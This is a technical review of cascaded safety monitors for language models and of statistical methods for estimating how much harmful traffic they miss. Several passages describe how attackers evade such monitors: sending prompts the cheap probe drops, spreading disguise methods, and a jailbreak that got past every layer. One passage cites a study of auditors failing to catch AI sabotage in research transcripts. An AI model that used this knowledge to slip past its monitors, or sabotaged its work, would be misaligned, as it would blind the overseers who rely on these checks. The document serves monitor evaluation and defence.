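The second stage was always the same full-sized language model, trained as a classifier. Of the first stages the researchers tried, two kinds worked best. One was a probe that scores every token, keeps a running average in which the newest token has half the weight, and outputs the highest value of that average. A short harmful passage can then raise the score of a long prompt, whereas a plain average over all tokens would dilute its effect. The other kind was a copy of the guarded model with only its last layer retrained.

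With either the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, the cascade cost less than a tenth as much as running the second stage on every prompt, with no significant loss in log-space AUROC (the average recall over FPRs from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale). The researchers put the probe's cost at 0.1% of the second stage's and the retrained layer's at 4.25%. To keep the total below a tenth of the second stage's cost, a cascade can escalate up to 9.9% of harmless prompts with the probe but only 5.75% with the retrained layer. To keep it below a twentieth, a cascade can escalate up to 4.9% with the probe and 0.75% with the retrained layer. The probe was the best first stage at costs below a twentieth.

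These costs are illustrative because the real ones are confidential. The tenfold saving is also relative to a monitor as large as the model it screens. Screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of the service, so a cascade that adds 10% would reduce that added cost by a factor of 2.5.

An average over such a wide range of FPRs can hide differences in recall at the low end. A cascade that escalates 5% of harmless prompts can never have an FPR above 5%, and its recall can't exceed the first stage's recall at that rate. FPRs from 5% to 10% make up 15% of the log-space average. Compared with the second stage alone, such a cascade could therefore have lower recall in that range and higher recall near 0.1%, or the reverse, and still have the same average.

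### How a weaker first stage can help, and when it may not

Over part of the cost range, some cascades did slightly better than their own second stage alone, which the researchers attribute to uncorrelated errors. Suppose the second stage, run on everything, flags 660 of 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 of 100,000 benign ones, and putting a probe in front of it removes 10 of those detections and 60 of those false alarms. If the team then lowers the second stage's threshold until the cascade again has 100 false alarms, the cascade has higher recall than the second stage alone as long as the lower threshold catches more than 10 additional harmful prompts.

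Some of the measured gain may be due to chance. The researchers traced each curve by varying the share of test prompts that the first stage escalates. A cascade that escalates everything is just the second stage, so the best point on the curve can't score below the second stage alone on the same prompts. The gain appeared with several first stages, and averaging over training runs removed some of the noise, so chance is unlikely to account for all of it. But every run used the same test prompts, so averaging doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of prompts.

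The researchers warn that the gain may not survive an attack. This applies to the example too, since an attacker could send only prompts like the 10 that the probe drops. The red-teamers who produced the 2,500 test prompts were attacking Claude 3.5 models. They did not know about these detectors, which were built on Claude 3 Sonnet models, and had no access to them. The results therefore show how the cascade handles attacks aimed at other targets, and the researchers call for direct red-teaming before anyone deploys such a cascade.

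### Google DeepMind's probe and Gemini cascade

Kramár and colleagues tested monitors for prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade sends prompts with probe scores in a middle band to a prompted language model, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade's probe takes a weighted average of token scores over each ten-token window and outputs the highest average. They trained 100 copies of the probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data separate from the training and test data.

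They measured that error as

weighted error = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is the miss rate or FPR on dataset i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks. With these weights, an extra 0.1 points of false alarms on one set of ordinary prompts costs as much as an extra point of misses on one set of attacks.

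The paper's test errors match the error rates for the individual datasets only if misses have a weight of 2, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% instead of 2.0%, and the selected probe's about 4.2% instead of 2.6%, so Flash's lead over the probe would be larger. With a weight of 2, misses account for only 9% of the total weight.

To choose the two thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by sending every case to the language model. They then let the probe decide cases from both ends of its score range, clearing the lowest-scoring and flagging the highest-scoring. At each step, they take cases from whichever end adds less error per language-model call avoided. This produces a curve of error against language-model use, from the language model alone to the probe alone.

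The lowest point on the curve for Flash defers about 8% of cases, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same point, and has a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can have a lower error than Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. But the 95% intervals for most points on the curves overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the apparent ranking.

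The paper is also unclear about which data were used to set the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that they used the validation data, and in another that they swept the thresholds and plotted the results on the test data, which they consider unproblematic because they varied only one parameter. If they did sweep on the test data, the cascade was bound to do at least as well as both detectors, because each detector alone is one end of the curve. Only the size of the improvement would then be in question, and the overlapping intervals leave that uncertain.

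The intervals for the cascade have a problem of their own. Kramár and colleagues calculate them from the approximation

cascade error ≈ (1 − f) × probe error + f × language-model error

where f is the share of cases deferred. This would be right if the cascade deferred cases at random. With f at 8%, it gives 0.92 × 2.64% + 0.08 × 2.04% = 2.59%, which is higher than Flash's error, although the measured cascade did better than Flash. The intervals for the probe reflect how much its error would vary if the team trained another 100 copies, and they leave out the sampling error from a limited number of test cases. For the cascade, that sampling error enters only through the small share of cases that Flash decides.

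### The selected probe and Flash, dataset by dataset

The weighted error doesn't show the large differences between the probe and the language model. Some of the paper's error rates don't match its listed sample sizes, so the counts below for the seven sets with fewer than 1,000 cases are the ones that reproduce the published percentages.

| Dataset | Cases | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
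| **False-positive rate** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 33,132 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 812 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Short hard negatives | 149 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 61 | 19.7% | 11.5% |
| **Miss rate** | | | |
| Short attacks | 431 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 231 | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 259 | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Public jailbreaks | 17,108 | 8.7% | 2.4% |
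| Automated red-teaming | 431 | 20.7% | 42.5% |

A language model wrote the automated red-teaming prompts by rephrasing the short attacks. The probe missed 42% of these prompts (exact 95% interval about 38% to 47%) and Flash missed 21% (about 17% to 25%), so sampling error does not explain the gap. The probe did better on public jailbreaks, although those 17,108 prompts are all versions of a few hundred short attacks.

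A cascade could improve on both detectors, since each is weak where the other is stronger. On the red-teaming prompts, Flash can catch one that the probe missed only if the probe's score falls in the band deferred to Flash. The table of errors by dataset has no row for the cascade, so its recall on these prompts is unknown. Kramár and colleagues write that a cascade can have a lower miss rate than the language model alone, but the chart they cite plots weighted error rather than miss rate.

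The probe's FPR of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts is also far above the range many deployers need. On 10 million ordinary prompts, it would produce about 70,000 false alarms, compared with about 5,000 for the cascade in the worked example. Flash's FPR of 0.3% is above 0.1% too. There are too few long prompts to test an FPR budget of 0.1%, because even zero false positives in 812 cases would support only an FPR below about 0.4%.

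An appendix gives some idea of what a lower FPR would cost. Kramár and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a weight of 1 for misses, which favours higher thresholds. The same probe design then had an FPR of 0.21% on ordinary short prompts, and its miss rates rose on every set of attacks:

| Dataset | Misses at 0.7% FPR | Misses at 0.21% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 9% | 17% |
| Long attacks | 3% | 10% |
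| Multi-turn attacks | 26% | 39% |
| Public jailbreaks | 2% | 8% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42% | 70% |

These figures are for the probe alone, and a cascade would recover some of the misses by deferring a band to Flash. But they show that recall measured at a 0.7% false-positive rate is a poor guide to recall at 0.1%, which is lower than either of these rates.

### Early work on high-stakes conversations

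In 2025, McKenzie and colleagues published one of the first tests of a probe combined with a language-model monitor. Their six test datasets contain 6,461 conversations, half of them high-stakes. The cascade escalates the k% of conversations nearest the median probe score. They varied k from 10% to 100% and measured the mean AUROC over the six datasets.

The cascade had a higher mean AUROC than either detector alone, except when the second stage was a prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which used the most compute. Even a language model that was worse than the probe improved the results, which suggests that the two make different errors. When the second stage was better than the probe, the cascade typically matched the second stage's performance with a half to a third of the compute. For example, a cascade that ran a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters on only 40%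 of the conversations did at least as well as that model did when run on all of them.

This saving is smaller than Anthropic's tenfold one, but the two tests are hard to compare. Anthropic's first stage could drop nearly all harmless prompts, and the researchers left out harmful prompts when calculating the saving. In McKenzie and colleagues' data, half of the conversations were positive, and the cascade used its budget on conversations in the middle of the ranking.

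The results provide little evidence about performance at low FPRs. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe had a recall of 43% and flagged the highest-scoring 22% or so of all conversations in this balanced data. A band around the median includes none of those conversations until k is about 56%. With a smaller k, the second stage never receives the benign conversations that the probe scores highest, so it can't clear the false alarms that matter most at an FPR of 1%. AUROC can still rise because it also depends on how well conversations with middling scores are ranked.

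The test data may also make the detectors look better than they are. GPT-4o labelled the conversations, and the researchers discarded those it rated as ambiguous, which are the cases a second stage mainly exists to settle. The datasets range from 86 to 2,984 conversations, yet each counts equally in the mean. McKenzie and colleagues present the cascade as an experiment and say they would not recommend routing cases around the median in a deployed system.

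### OpenAI's figures for each tier

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that covers all traffic to the company's GPT-5 reasoning models in ChatGPT. The first tier is a fast classifier that flags content about biology. A reasoning model then checks whether the flagged content falls into a prohibited category of biological threat. The monitor screens users' messages, calls to external tools and GPT-5's final output.

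| Tier | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content among conversations about biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Each recall is for a single tier, and the tiers have different positive cases, so their product, 80.4%, is not the monitor's end-to-end recall. The classifier's 96% is its recall on all conversations about biology, most of which are presumably harmless, and it may recognize dangerous ones more or less often. An attacker who disguises the topic would lower that recall. Because the positive cases differ, the two figures also can't be used to calculate the limits on end-to-end recall that hold under any dependence between stages.

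The second tier's test set was also deliberately hard. It included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology. The monitor probably catches more than 83.8% of plainly dangerous conversations, but its recall on live traffic can't be calculated from that figure.

OpenAI gives no FPRs or sample sizes with these results. Precision does not determine the FPR unless the share of positive cases in the test set, π, is also known:

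FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π)

The FPRs would be 34% for the topic classifier and 46% for the reasoning monitor if half the examples were positive, and 3.8% and 5.1% if a tenth were. Neither pair of rates applies to ordinary traffic. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval for either recall without the sample sizes.

The closest thing to an end-to-end result in the card comes from red-teaming. Participants on Gray Swan, a platform for public jailbreaking contests, submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI sorted them into six groups, reviewed ten from each, and found that its output monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. OpenAI attributes the other two to grading errors. Jailbreaks in the same group probably succeed or fail together, so the 60 reviews may amount to only six independent tests, and catching six out of six is compatible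 with a miss rate as high as 39%. OpenAI also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with inside information about the safeguards, found one jailbreak that got past every layer.

For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the figures from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product with the same monitor, rather than retesting the two tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) refers back to the GPT-5 card for its biology safeguards. It also describes a cybersecurity monitor with the same two-tier design, but gives no recall, precision or FPR for it. OpenAI has since released newer models, including the one described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the 2025 figures may not describe its current monitors.

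### The tests side by side

The Gemini study has two rows because its results by dataset are for single detectors, while its results for the cascade are weighted errors.

| Test | Whole pipeline or stage | FPR | Harmful cases | Intervals | Thresholds tuned on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whole cascade, prompts only | Average over 0.1% to 10% | About 6,500 | None; averages over training runs | Escalated share varied on test data |
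| Kramár and colleagues, cascade | Whole cascade, prompts only | Part of the weighted error | About 18,000, mostly versions of the same attacks | 95%, mostly overlapping | Unclear; the paper describes both validation and test data |
| Kramár and colleagues, by dataset | Single detectors | 0.7% for the probe and 0.3% for Flash on ordinary short prompts | 231 to 17,108 per dataset | None by dataset | No; the probe's threshold came from validation data |
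| McKenzie and colleagues | Whole cascade | None fixed; AUROC | About 3,230 | 95% for single detectors, over three training runs | No threshold; test scores set the band, without labels |
| OpenAI | Each tier separately | Not given | Not given | None | Not stated |

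## Estimating missed cases in live traffic

Recall measured on a test set applies only to the kinds of harmful examples in that set. To measure recall on its own traffic, a deployer has to know how many harmful exchanges the cascade missed, but normally nobody reads the exchanges it lets through.

### Verification bias

Reviewers usually read only what the pipeline flags. In the worked example, they find 855 harmful exchanges among the 5,855 flags. That is enough to calculate precision but not recall, because the flags would be the same whether the cascade had missed 145 harmful exchanges or 14,500. If the team counted only the harm it had confirmed, it would calculate recall as 855 out of 855, or 100%, in both cases.

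Medical researchers use the term verification bias for the error that arises when doctors check a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. The scan caught 50 of the 55 confirmed cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

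Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It treats the patients who had a biopsy as typical of everyone with the same scan result. The 50 cancers come from three-quarters of the abnormal scans, so they represent about 67. The other 5 come from a tenth of the normal scans, so they represent 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%. For a monitor, the same calculation is

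R = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and discarded cases, and p₁ and p₀ are the harmful shares that reviewers find in a sample of each.

The formula is wrong if anything besides the pipeline's verdict influences which cases reviewers read. If they read the discarded exchanges that somebody complained about, p₀ will be too high and the estimated recall too low. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision estimates can be biased in the same way. A team that reads only half its flags, choosing those from accounts it already distrusts, will overstate its precision.

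Even with properly chosen cases, the correction is very sensitive to small counts. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no false negatives. A single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. Screening tests and monitors are both meant to leave few false negatives, so the correction is least reliable for the ones that work best.

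### Random audits of discarded traffic

Legal discovery poses a similar problem, because a party to a lawsuit searches up to millions of documents for relevant ones and needs to know how many it missed. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) estimates recall with the formula above, using random samples of the retrieved and unretrieved documents. Webber points out that a small sample of unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones and so suggest perfect recall. Anyone who checks their own search therefore has an incentive to keep the sample small.

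In the worked example, a random audit of 10,000 discarded exchanges cannot produce a recall estimate near the true 85.5%. The discarded traffic holds 145 harmful exchanges among 9,994,145, or one in about 69,000, so the sample contains 0.145 of them on average. About 86% of the time reviewers find none, and the formula gives a recall of 100%. If they find one, it represents about 1,000 misses and the estimate drops to 46%. If they find two, it drops to 30%.

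A confidence limit accounts for sampling uncertainty but is not much more useful. By the rule of three, an audit that finds no misses in 10,000 items is compatible with up to about 3,000 misses in the discarded traffic. The cascade caught 855 cases, so the team can claim only that recall is at least 855 / 3,855, or about 22%.

Webber compared nine ways of calculating a recall interval in simulations, including one modelled on legal searches. The method in use at the time, a normal approximation, produced 95% intervals that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one team in a 2009 search competition, it gave an interval from 49% to 107%. He recommends a Bayesian method that starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each segment holds, then simulates the numbers compatible with the samples. For the same team, this method gave an interval from 45% to 93%. For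 the clean audit of 10,000 exchanges, it gives an interval from about 25% to almost 100%.

Even a large random sample may provide almost no information about recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes software vendors and commentators for describing a random sample of 2,400 documents as having a "margin of error of ±2%". That margin applies to the share of all documents that are relevant, not to recall. In the worked example, 2,400 exchanges drawn from all traffic would contain 0.24 harmful ones on average.

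The size of audit that a team needs depends on how an error in the estimated number of misses affects recall:

error in R ≈ R(1 − R) × relative error in the number of misses

At a recall of 85.5%, a 50% error in the estimated number of misses changes the recall estimate by about six points. To estimate the misses to within 50% at 95% confidence, reviewers have to find about 16 of them, which takes 1.1 million random audits. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube measures rule-breaking videos, gives 100 positive cases as the number needed for a relative error of 20%. Finding 100 of the 145 misses would require reading about 6.9 million discarded exchanges.

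### Separate samples for cleared and never-escalated traffic

A team can save some of this work by dividing the traffic into groups, or strata, and sampling each at its own rate. A cascade has obvious strata:

| Part of the traffic | Exchanges | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,855 | 855 | 1 in 7 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 495,045 | 95 | 1 in 5,200 |
| Never escalated | 9,499,100 | 50 | 1 in 190,000 |

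Because exchanges are sampled at different rates, the team weights each miss by one divided by the probability that its exchange was sampled. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives the same result as applying the Begg-Greenes projection to each stratum. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version for patients who took three screening tests.

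Suppose reviewers read 20,000 exchanges from each of the two discarded strata. That is about one in 25 of the cleared exchanges and one in 475 of the never-escalated ones, so each miss they find counts as about 25 in the first stratum and 475 in the second. On average, they will find about four misses among the cleared exchanges and 0.1 among the never-escalated ones. If they find four among the cleared exchanges and none among the others, they estimate 99 misses in total and a recall of 90%.

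This audit gives a usable estimate of the second stage's conditional recall, with an interval of about 77% to 97%. For the whole cascade, the lower bound on recall is only about 30%, because well over 1,000 misses could remain among the never-escalated exchanges even though a sample of 20,000 contained none.

To show that the first stage missed no more than 50 harmful exchanges, the team would have to audit about 570,000 exchanges that were never escalated and find none harmful. It will probably need a larger sample unless the first stage missed far fewer than 50. If the first stage missed 50, a sample of 570,000 would contain three of them on average, and would contain none only 5% of the time.

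The standard error of the estimate is smallest when each stratum's share of the audits is proportional to N√p, where N is its size and p its harmful share. Here, 76% of the audits should go to never-escalated traffic, although it holds only a third of the misses, because each miss found there carries so much weight in the estimate. Compared with a simple random sample of all discarded traffic, this allocation reduces the number of audits needed for the same precision by 43%, from 1.1 million to about 620,000.

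The team also has to sample from a record of all traffic, because a filter's own logs would not include chats that never passed through it. TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that sampling the filters' logs could not have revealed.

### Sampling by score

A finer version of the same method gives every exchange its own sampling probability, based on a detector's score. If πᵢ is the probability of sampling exchange i, the estimated number of misses is

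M = Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the harmful exchanges that reviewers find

This estimate is correct on average as long as every exchange has some chance of selection. Liu shows that the best sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the chance that an exchange is harmful. If one exchange is 100 times as likely to be harmful as another, the team should sample it ten times as often.

Online platforms already do this. Meta samples more heavily in the parts of its services where people see more violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that sets an item's sampling weight by multiplying its number of views by a risk score. With the same number of labels, it finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, the risk score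 narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, equivalent to using about 3.4 times as many labels. Relying too heavily on the score widened the interval instead. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few low-scoring items then carried very large weights in the estimate.

The violations in that simulation mostly had high risk scores. In a cascade's never-escalated traffic, every miss is an exchange that the probe scored below the threshold, and some may have scored far below it. Suppose the team audits 100,000 of these exchanges, taking 80,000 from the tenth with the highest probe scores and 20,000 from the rest. The value of doing so depends on where the 50 misses are:

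| | 45 of 50 misses in the top tenth | 5 of 50 misses in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average number found, random sample | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average number found, sampling by score | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of estimated misses, random sample | 69 | 69 |
| Standard error of estimated misses, sampling by score | 51 | 139 |

In the favourable case, reviewers find seven times as many misses, but the standard error falls by only about a quarter because the five low-scoring misses still contribute most of it. In the unfavourable case, the standard error doubles, and the team probably wouldn't notice because about 90% of such audits contain no low-scoring misses. In those audits, the estimate is about 5 misses on average instead of 50, and the standard error calculated from the sample is far too small.

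Liu warns of this underestimated error, and also of people shifting towards videos that the classifier is likely to miss. He recommends drawing part of the sample without regard to the score. If half of the audits are uniformly random, every exchange has at least half the chance of selection it would have in a fully random sample, so the standard error is at most 41% higher than that sample's. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, instead adjust the sampling probabilities as labels come in. They designed their method for problems where positives are as rare as one in a million.

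A score from a different detector would help more, because the probe has already misranked the harmful exchanges in this traffic. The second stage has already scored the traffic that was escalated and then cleared, but the team has to run another detector on traffic that was never escalated.

### Reviewers' mistakes

A language model could read all 570,000 exchanges. Pinterest uses one to label more than a million items a day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. But every calculation so far assumes that the reviewer is always right.

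Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks 0.1% of benign exchanges as harmful. In an audit of 10,000 discarded exchanges, the reviewer would report about ten false misses, while the audit would contain 0.145 real ones on average. Taking those ten misses at face value and scaling up to all the discarded traffic would give 10,000 misses and a recall of 8%. The audit of 570,000 never-escalated exchanges would produce about 570 false misses and three real ones. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about a much milder case, in which 0.1% of items are violations and a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as true ones. In the cascade's discarded traffic, harm is about 70 times rarer than that 0.1%. To keep false misses to a tenth of the real ones, a reviewer could wrongly mark only about one benign exchange in 700,000.

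The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, subtracts the errors that a reviewer should make:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

where θ is the true harmful share, m is the share that the reviewer marks as harmful, r is the reviewer's recall and f is the reviewer's FPR. With r at 90% and f at exactly 0.1%, an audit of 10,000 in which the reviewer reports ten misses gives an estimate of zero. With eleven, the estimate is about 1,100 misses and a recall of 43%. With nine, it is negative.

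Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero, as in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). For a monitor, an estimate of zero misses gives an estimated recall of 100%, which would happen in about 57% of audits in this example.

In practice nobody knows f exactly, and the uncertainty about it adds to the error. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance as

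SE² = [m(1 − m)/n + θ²r(1 − r)/n_h + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/n_b] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of audits, and n_h and n_b are the numbers of harmful and benign cases used to measure the reviewer's r and f. If the team audits 10,000 exchanges and measures f on another 10,000, the standard error is about 5,000 misses, and the true number is 145. Edwards and colleagues' own example is far less extreme, and the correction still leaves little information. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, because the test's FPR came from only 32 people without HIV.

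*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when r − f is small, which happens when the reviewer is weak. Here the reviewer is good and r − f is almost 0.9, but the correction is still unstable because it subtracts two nearly equal rates, m and f. The paper also considers prediction-powered inference, which starts from a sample labelled by people and uses a model's labels on a larger sample to reduce the variance. With harm this rare, about 99% of what the reviewer marks as harmful is benign, so its labels would reduce the variance by only about 1%, and people would still have to find enough misses themselves.

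The practical remedy is for experts to reread every reported miss. Ten reports take an afternoon, and even 570 are manageable. If the experts reject all the false ones, f is effectively zero and no subtraction is needed. But they may not catch them all. At Pinterest, experts found that the labeller's false positives were rarely harmless content and mostly fell close to the policy's boundary, where a second reader can easily make the same mistake. The team therefore has to write down where that boundary is before it starts counting.

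Cleared exchanges are more likely to be borderline than those never escalated, so the reviewer false-positive rate, f, should be measured separately in each stratum. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026), a study of fault detection in machines, also uses separate rates, assuming 5% to 10% for clear recordings and 15% to 30% for a group with many hard ones.

A second review of only the reported misses won't find those that the first reviewer overlooked. A clean audit of n cases limits the harmful share to about 3 / (n × r), where r is the reviewer's recall, so a reviewer who catches half of the harmful cases has to read twice as many. For long records of an AI agent's work, half may be realistic. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that human auditors flagged 30 of 55 transcripts with sabotage and 17 of 49 without it. At that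 recall, the number of clean audits required rises from 570,000 to more than a million. At that false-positive rate, about 35%, reviewers would almost certainly flag some harmless cases, so an audit of this size wouldn't come back clean even if there were no harmful cases in it.

### Detectors as auditors

A team that can't afford enough human audits can run other detectors on the discarded traffic and have people read only what those detectors flag. The simplest choice is the cascade's own second stage. The team sends it a random fraction of the exchanges that the first stage would have dropped, and weights the results to account for the sampling.

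In the worked example, sending 570,000 of these exchanges to the second stage would slightly more than double its workload. If it flags 1% of them, people read 5,700 exchanges instead of 570,000. The sample would contain about three of the first stage's 50 misses. But the second stage won't catch all the misses it sees, and correlated errors make it worse at catching those the first stage dropped. If it would catch 20 of the 50, the estimate would average about 20 instead of 50. Correcting the estimate requires the second stage's recall on dropped cases, which can be measured only with labelled examples. Random escalation also does not count the 95 harmful exchanges that the second stage has already cleared.

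It does measure what the cascade loses by not escalating everything, which a team needs to know when setting the first threshold. Such checks can also run continuously. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses inverse-probability weights to keep an AI system's error rate within a target while people audit only some of its decisions. Its extension to the false-negative rate assumes that audits never increase the number of later errors.

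A stronger monitor can catch misses of both kinds. It can run offline on a sample of traffic, where no user is waiting for a reply, and so use far more computation per exchange. An early example is Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping and summarizing conversations while protecting users' privacy. *Clio* (2024) reports that the tool revealed patterns of missed cases and false alarms in the company's safety classifiers. However, finding a pattern of misses is much easier than counting them.

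The team can estimate the cascade's recall by taking the harmful exchanges that the offline monitor finds in all traffic and calculating the share that the cascade also flagged. This share equals the cascade's recall only if the offline monitor is equally likely to find the cases that the cascade caught and those it missed. Suppose the offline monitor finds 95% of the 855 harmful exchanges that the cascade flagged and 60% of the 145 that it missed. The estimated recall is then 812 / 899, or 90%, about five points above the true recall of 85.5%.

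An offline monitor that reports few problems may still miss many. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a recall of about 20%, measured over types of defect, for a language model that judged the work of transaction agents in production. On one set of conversations the model reported no defects, so there were no detections for the Rogan-Gladen correction to scale up.

Ecologists use the same comparison to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, catch a second batch and see how many have marks. With two detectors, the capture-recapture estimate of the number of harmful cases is

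N = n₁n₂ / n₁₂

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each detector catches and n₁₂ is the number that both catch. The estimated recall of the first detector is n₁ / N = n₁₂ / n₂, which is the share of the second detector's catches that the first also caught. The method therefore needs the same assumption of independence as the offline monitor.

Yang's counts for monitors of agent actions, where the true number of harmful actions is known to be 560, show how much that assumption matters:

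| | Two Claude judges | Rule layer and one Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 471 | 433 |
| Caught by only one | 60 | 120 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 2 | 8 |
| Actual number missed by both | 29 | 7 |
| Estimated recall of the Claude judge | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| Actual recall of the Claude judge | 89.5% | 89.5% |

With the two judges as detectors, the capture-recapture estimate accounts for only 2 of the 29 cases that both missed. With the rule layer as the second detector, the estimate is nearly exact. On live traffic, a team doesn't know the true number of misses, so it can't tell how accurate its estimate is. Because detectors' misses usually overlap, the estimated recall is likely to be too high, and treating it as an upper limit is safer.

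### Planted cases and reports from outside

Planting avoids the need to search for rare cases. The team inserts its own harmful exchanges into live traffic, without telling the reviewers which ones they are, and counts how many the pipeline flags. If it plants 200 and the pipeline flags 171, the recall on planted cases is 85.5%, with an interval from about 80% to 90%. The audits of discarded traffic described above would all take more work to produce an interval this narrow.

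Planted cases pass through the production system, so they also expose faults that an offline test can't. A harmful exchange planted among the chats of Anthropic's contractors would have shown that the filters were off. If people make the final decision, the recall estimate also includes their mistakes, as long as planted cases are too rare to change how they read. The auditors who looked for sabotage were told to expect it in half of the transcripts, and the researchers caution that a different expectation could change their behaviour.

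The estimate applies to real traffic only if the planted cases are as hard to catch as real ones. A team can plant only the kinds of misuse it has thought of, and a kind it overlooked may also be missing from the detectors' training data. Cases written by a language model may also be easier than real ones for a cascade whose second stage is a language model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) tests AI reviewers of scientific papers by planting errors that a language model wrote. A manual check found that 82.5% of them were genuine errors, but the paper warns that they may be the sort that language models notice, so recall on them could overstate recall on the errors that matter to experts.

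Reports from outside the monitoring system come from real cases that the team didn't choose. SecurityBrief New Zealand describes OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 20, all flagged, the miss rate on cases of that kind could still be 14%. Employees also report what they notice, which is probably easier for a monitor to catch than subtle misbehaviour. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports from users.

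The share of outside reports that a monitor had flagged doesn't measure its recall if the monitor blocks what it flags. Blocking prevents the harm, so almost every incident reported from outside is a miss, whether the recall is 50% or 99%. These reports can only give a minimum number of misses. If investigators trace 60 separate incidents to exchanges that the cascade in the worked example let through, its recall is at most 855 / 915, or 93%.

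## What recall means when an attacker adapts to the cascade

The estimates so far treat harmful traffic as a fixed population. An adaptive attacker changes their requests until one gets through and then sends more like it, so harmful traffic shifts toward requests the cascade misses. Suppose a cascade catches 85.5% of ordinary misuse but only 5% of requests disguised in a newly discovered way. If that disguise spreads to 30% of harmful traffic, overall recall drops to 61%, even though the cascade hasn't changed.

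### Average recall, recall at a given effort, and effort to bypass

Let R(a) be the share of harmful requests that the complete cascade flags when people disguise them with method a, counting plain wording as one of the methods. People who say that a monitor has "95% recall" or "holds up against attackers" could mean any of these:

- **Average recall** is Σ wₐR(a), where wₐ is the share of harmful traffic that uses method a. It tells a deployer how much of the misuse in a particular population the cascade catches.
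- **Recall at a given effort** is the lowest R(a) among the methods that an attacker can find in, say, 40 hours. It tells a deployer how much protection is left against someone who will work that long.
- **Effort to bypass** is the time an attacker needs to find a method that pushes R(a) below a chosen level, such as 50%. It tells a deployer how long the cascade holds out.

Recall at a given effort and the effort needed to bypass the cascade can both be read from the same curve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes drawing such a curve for each member of a red team, of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent evading the safeguards. The curve jumps if someone finds a universal jailbreak, which the paper defines as a simple procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give.

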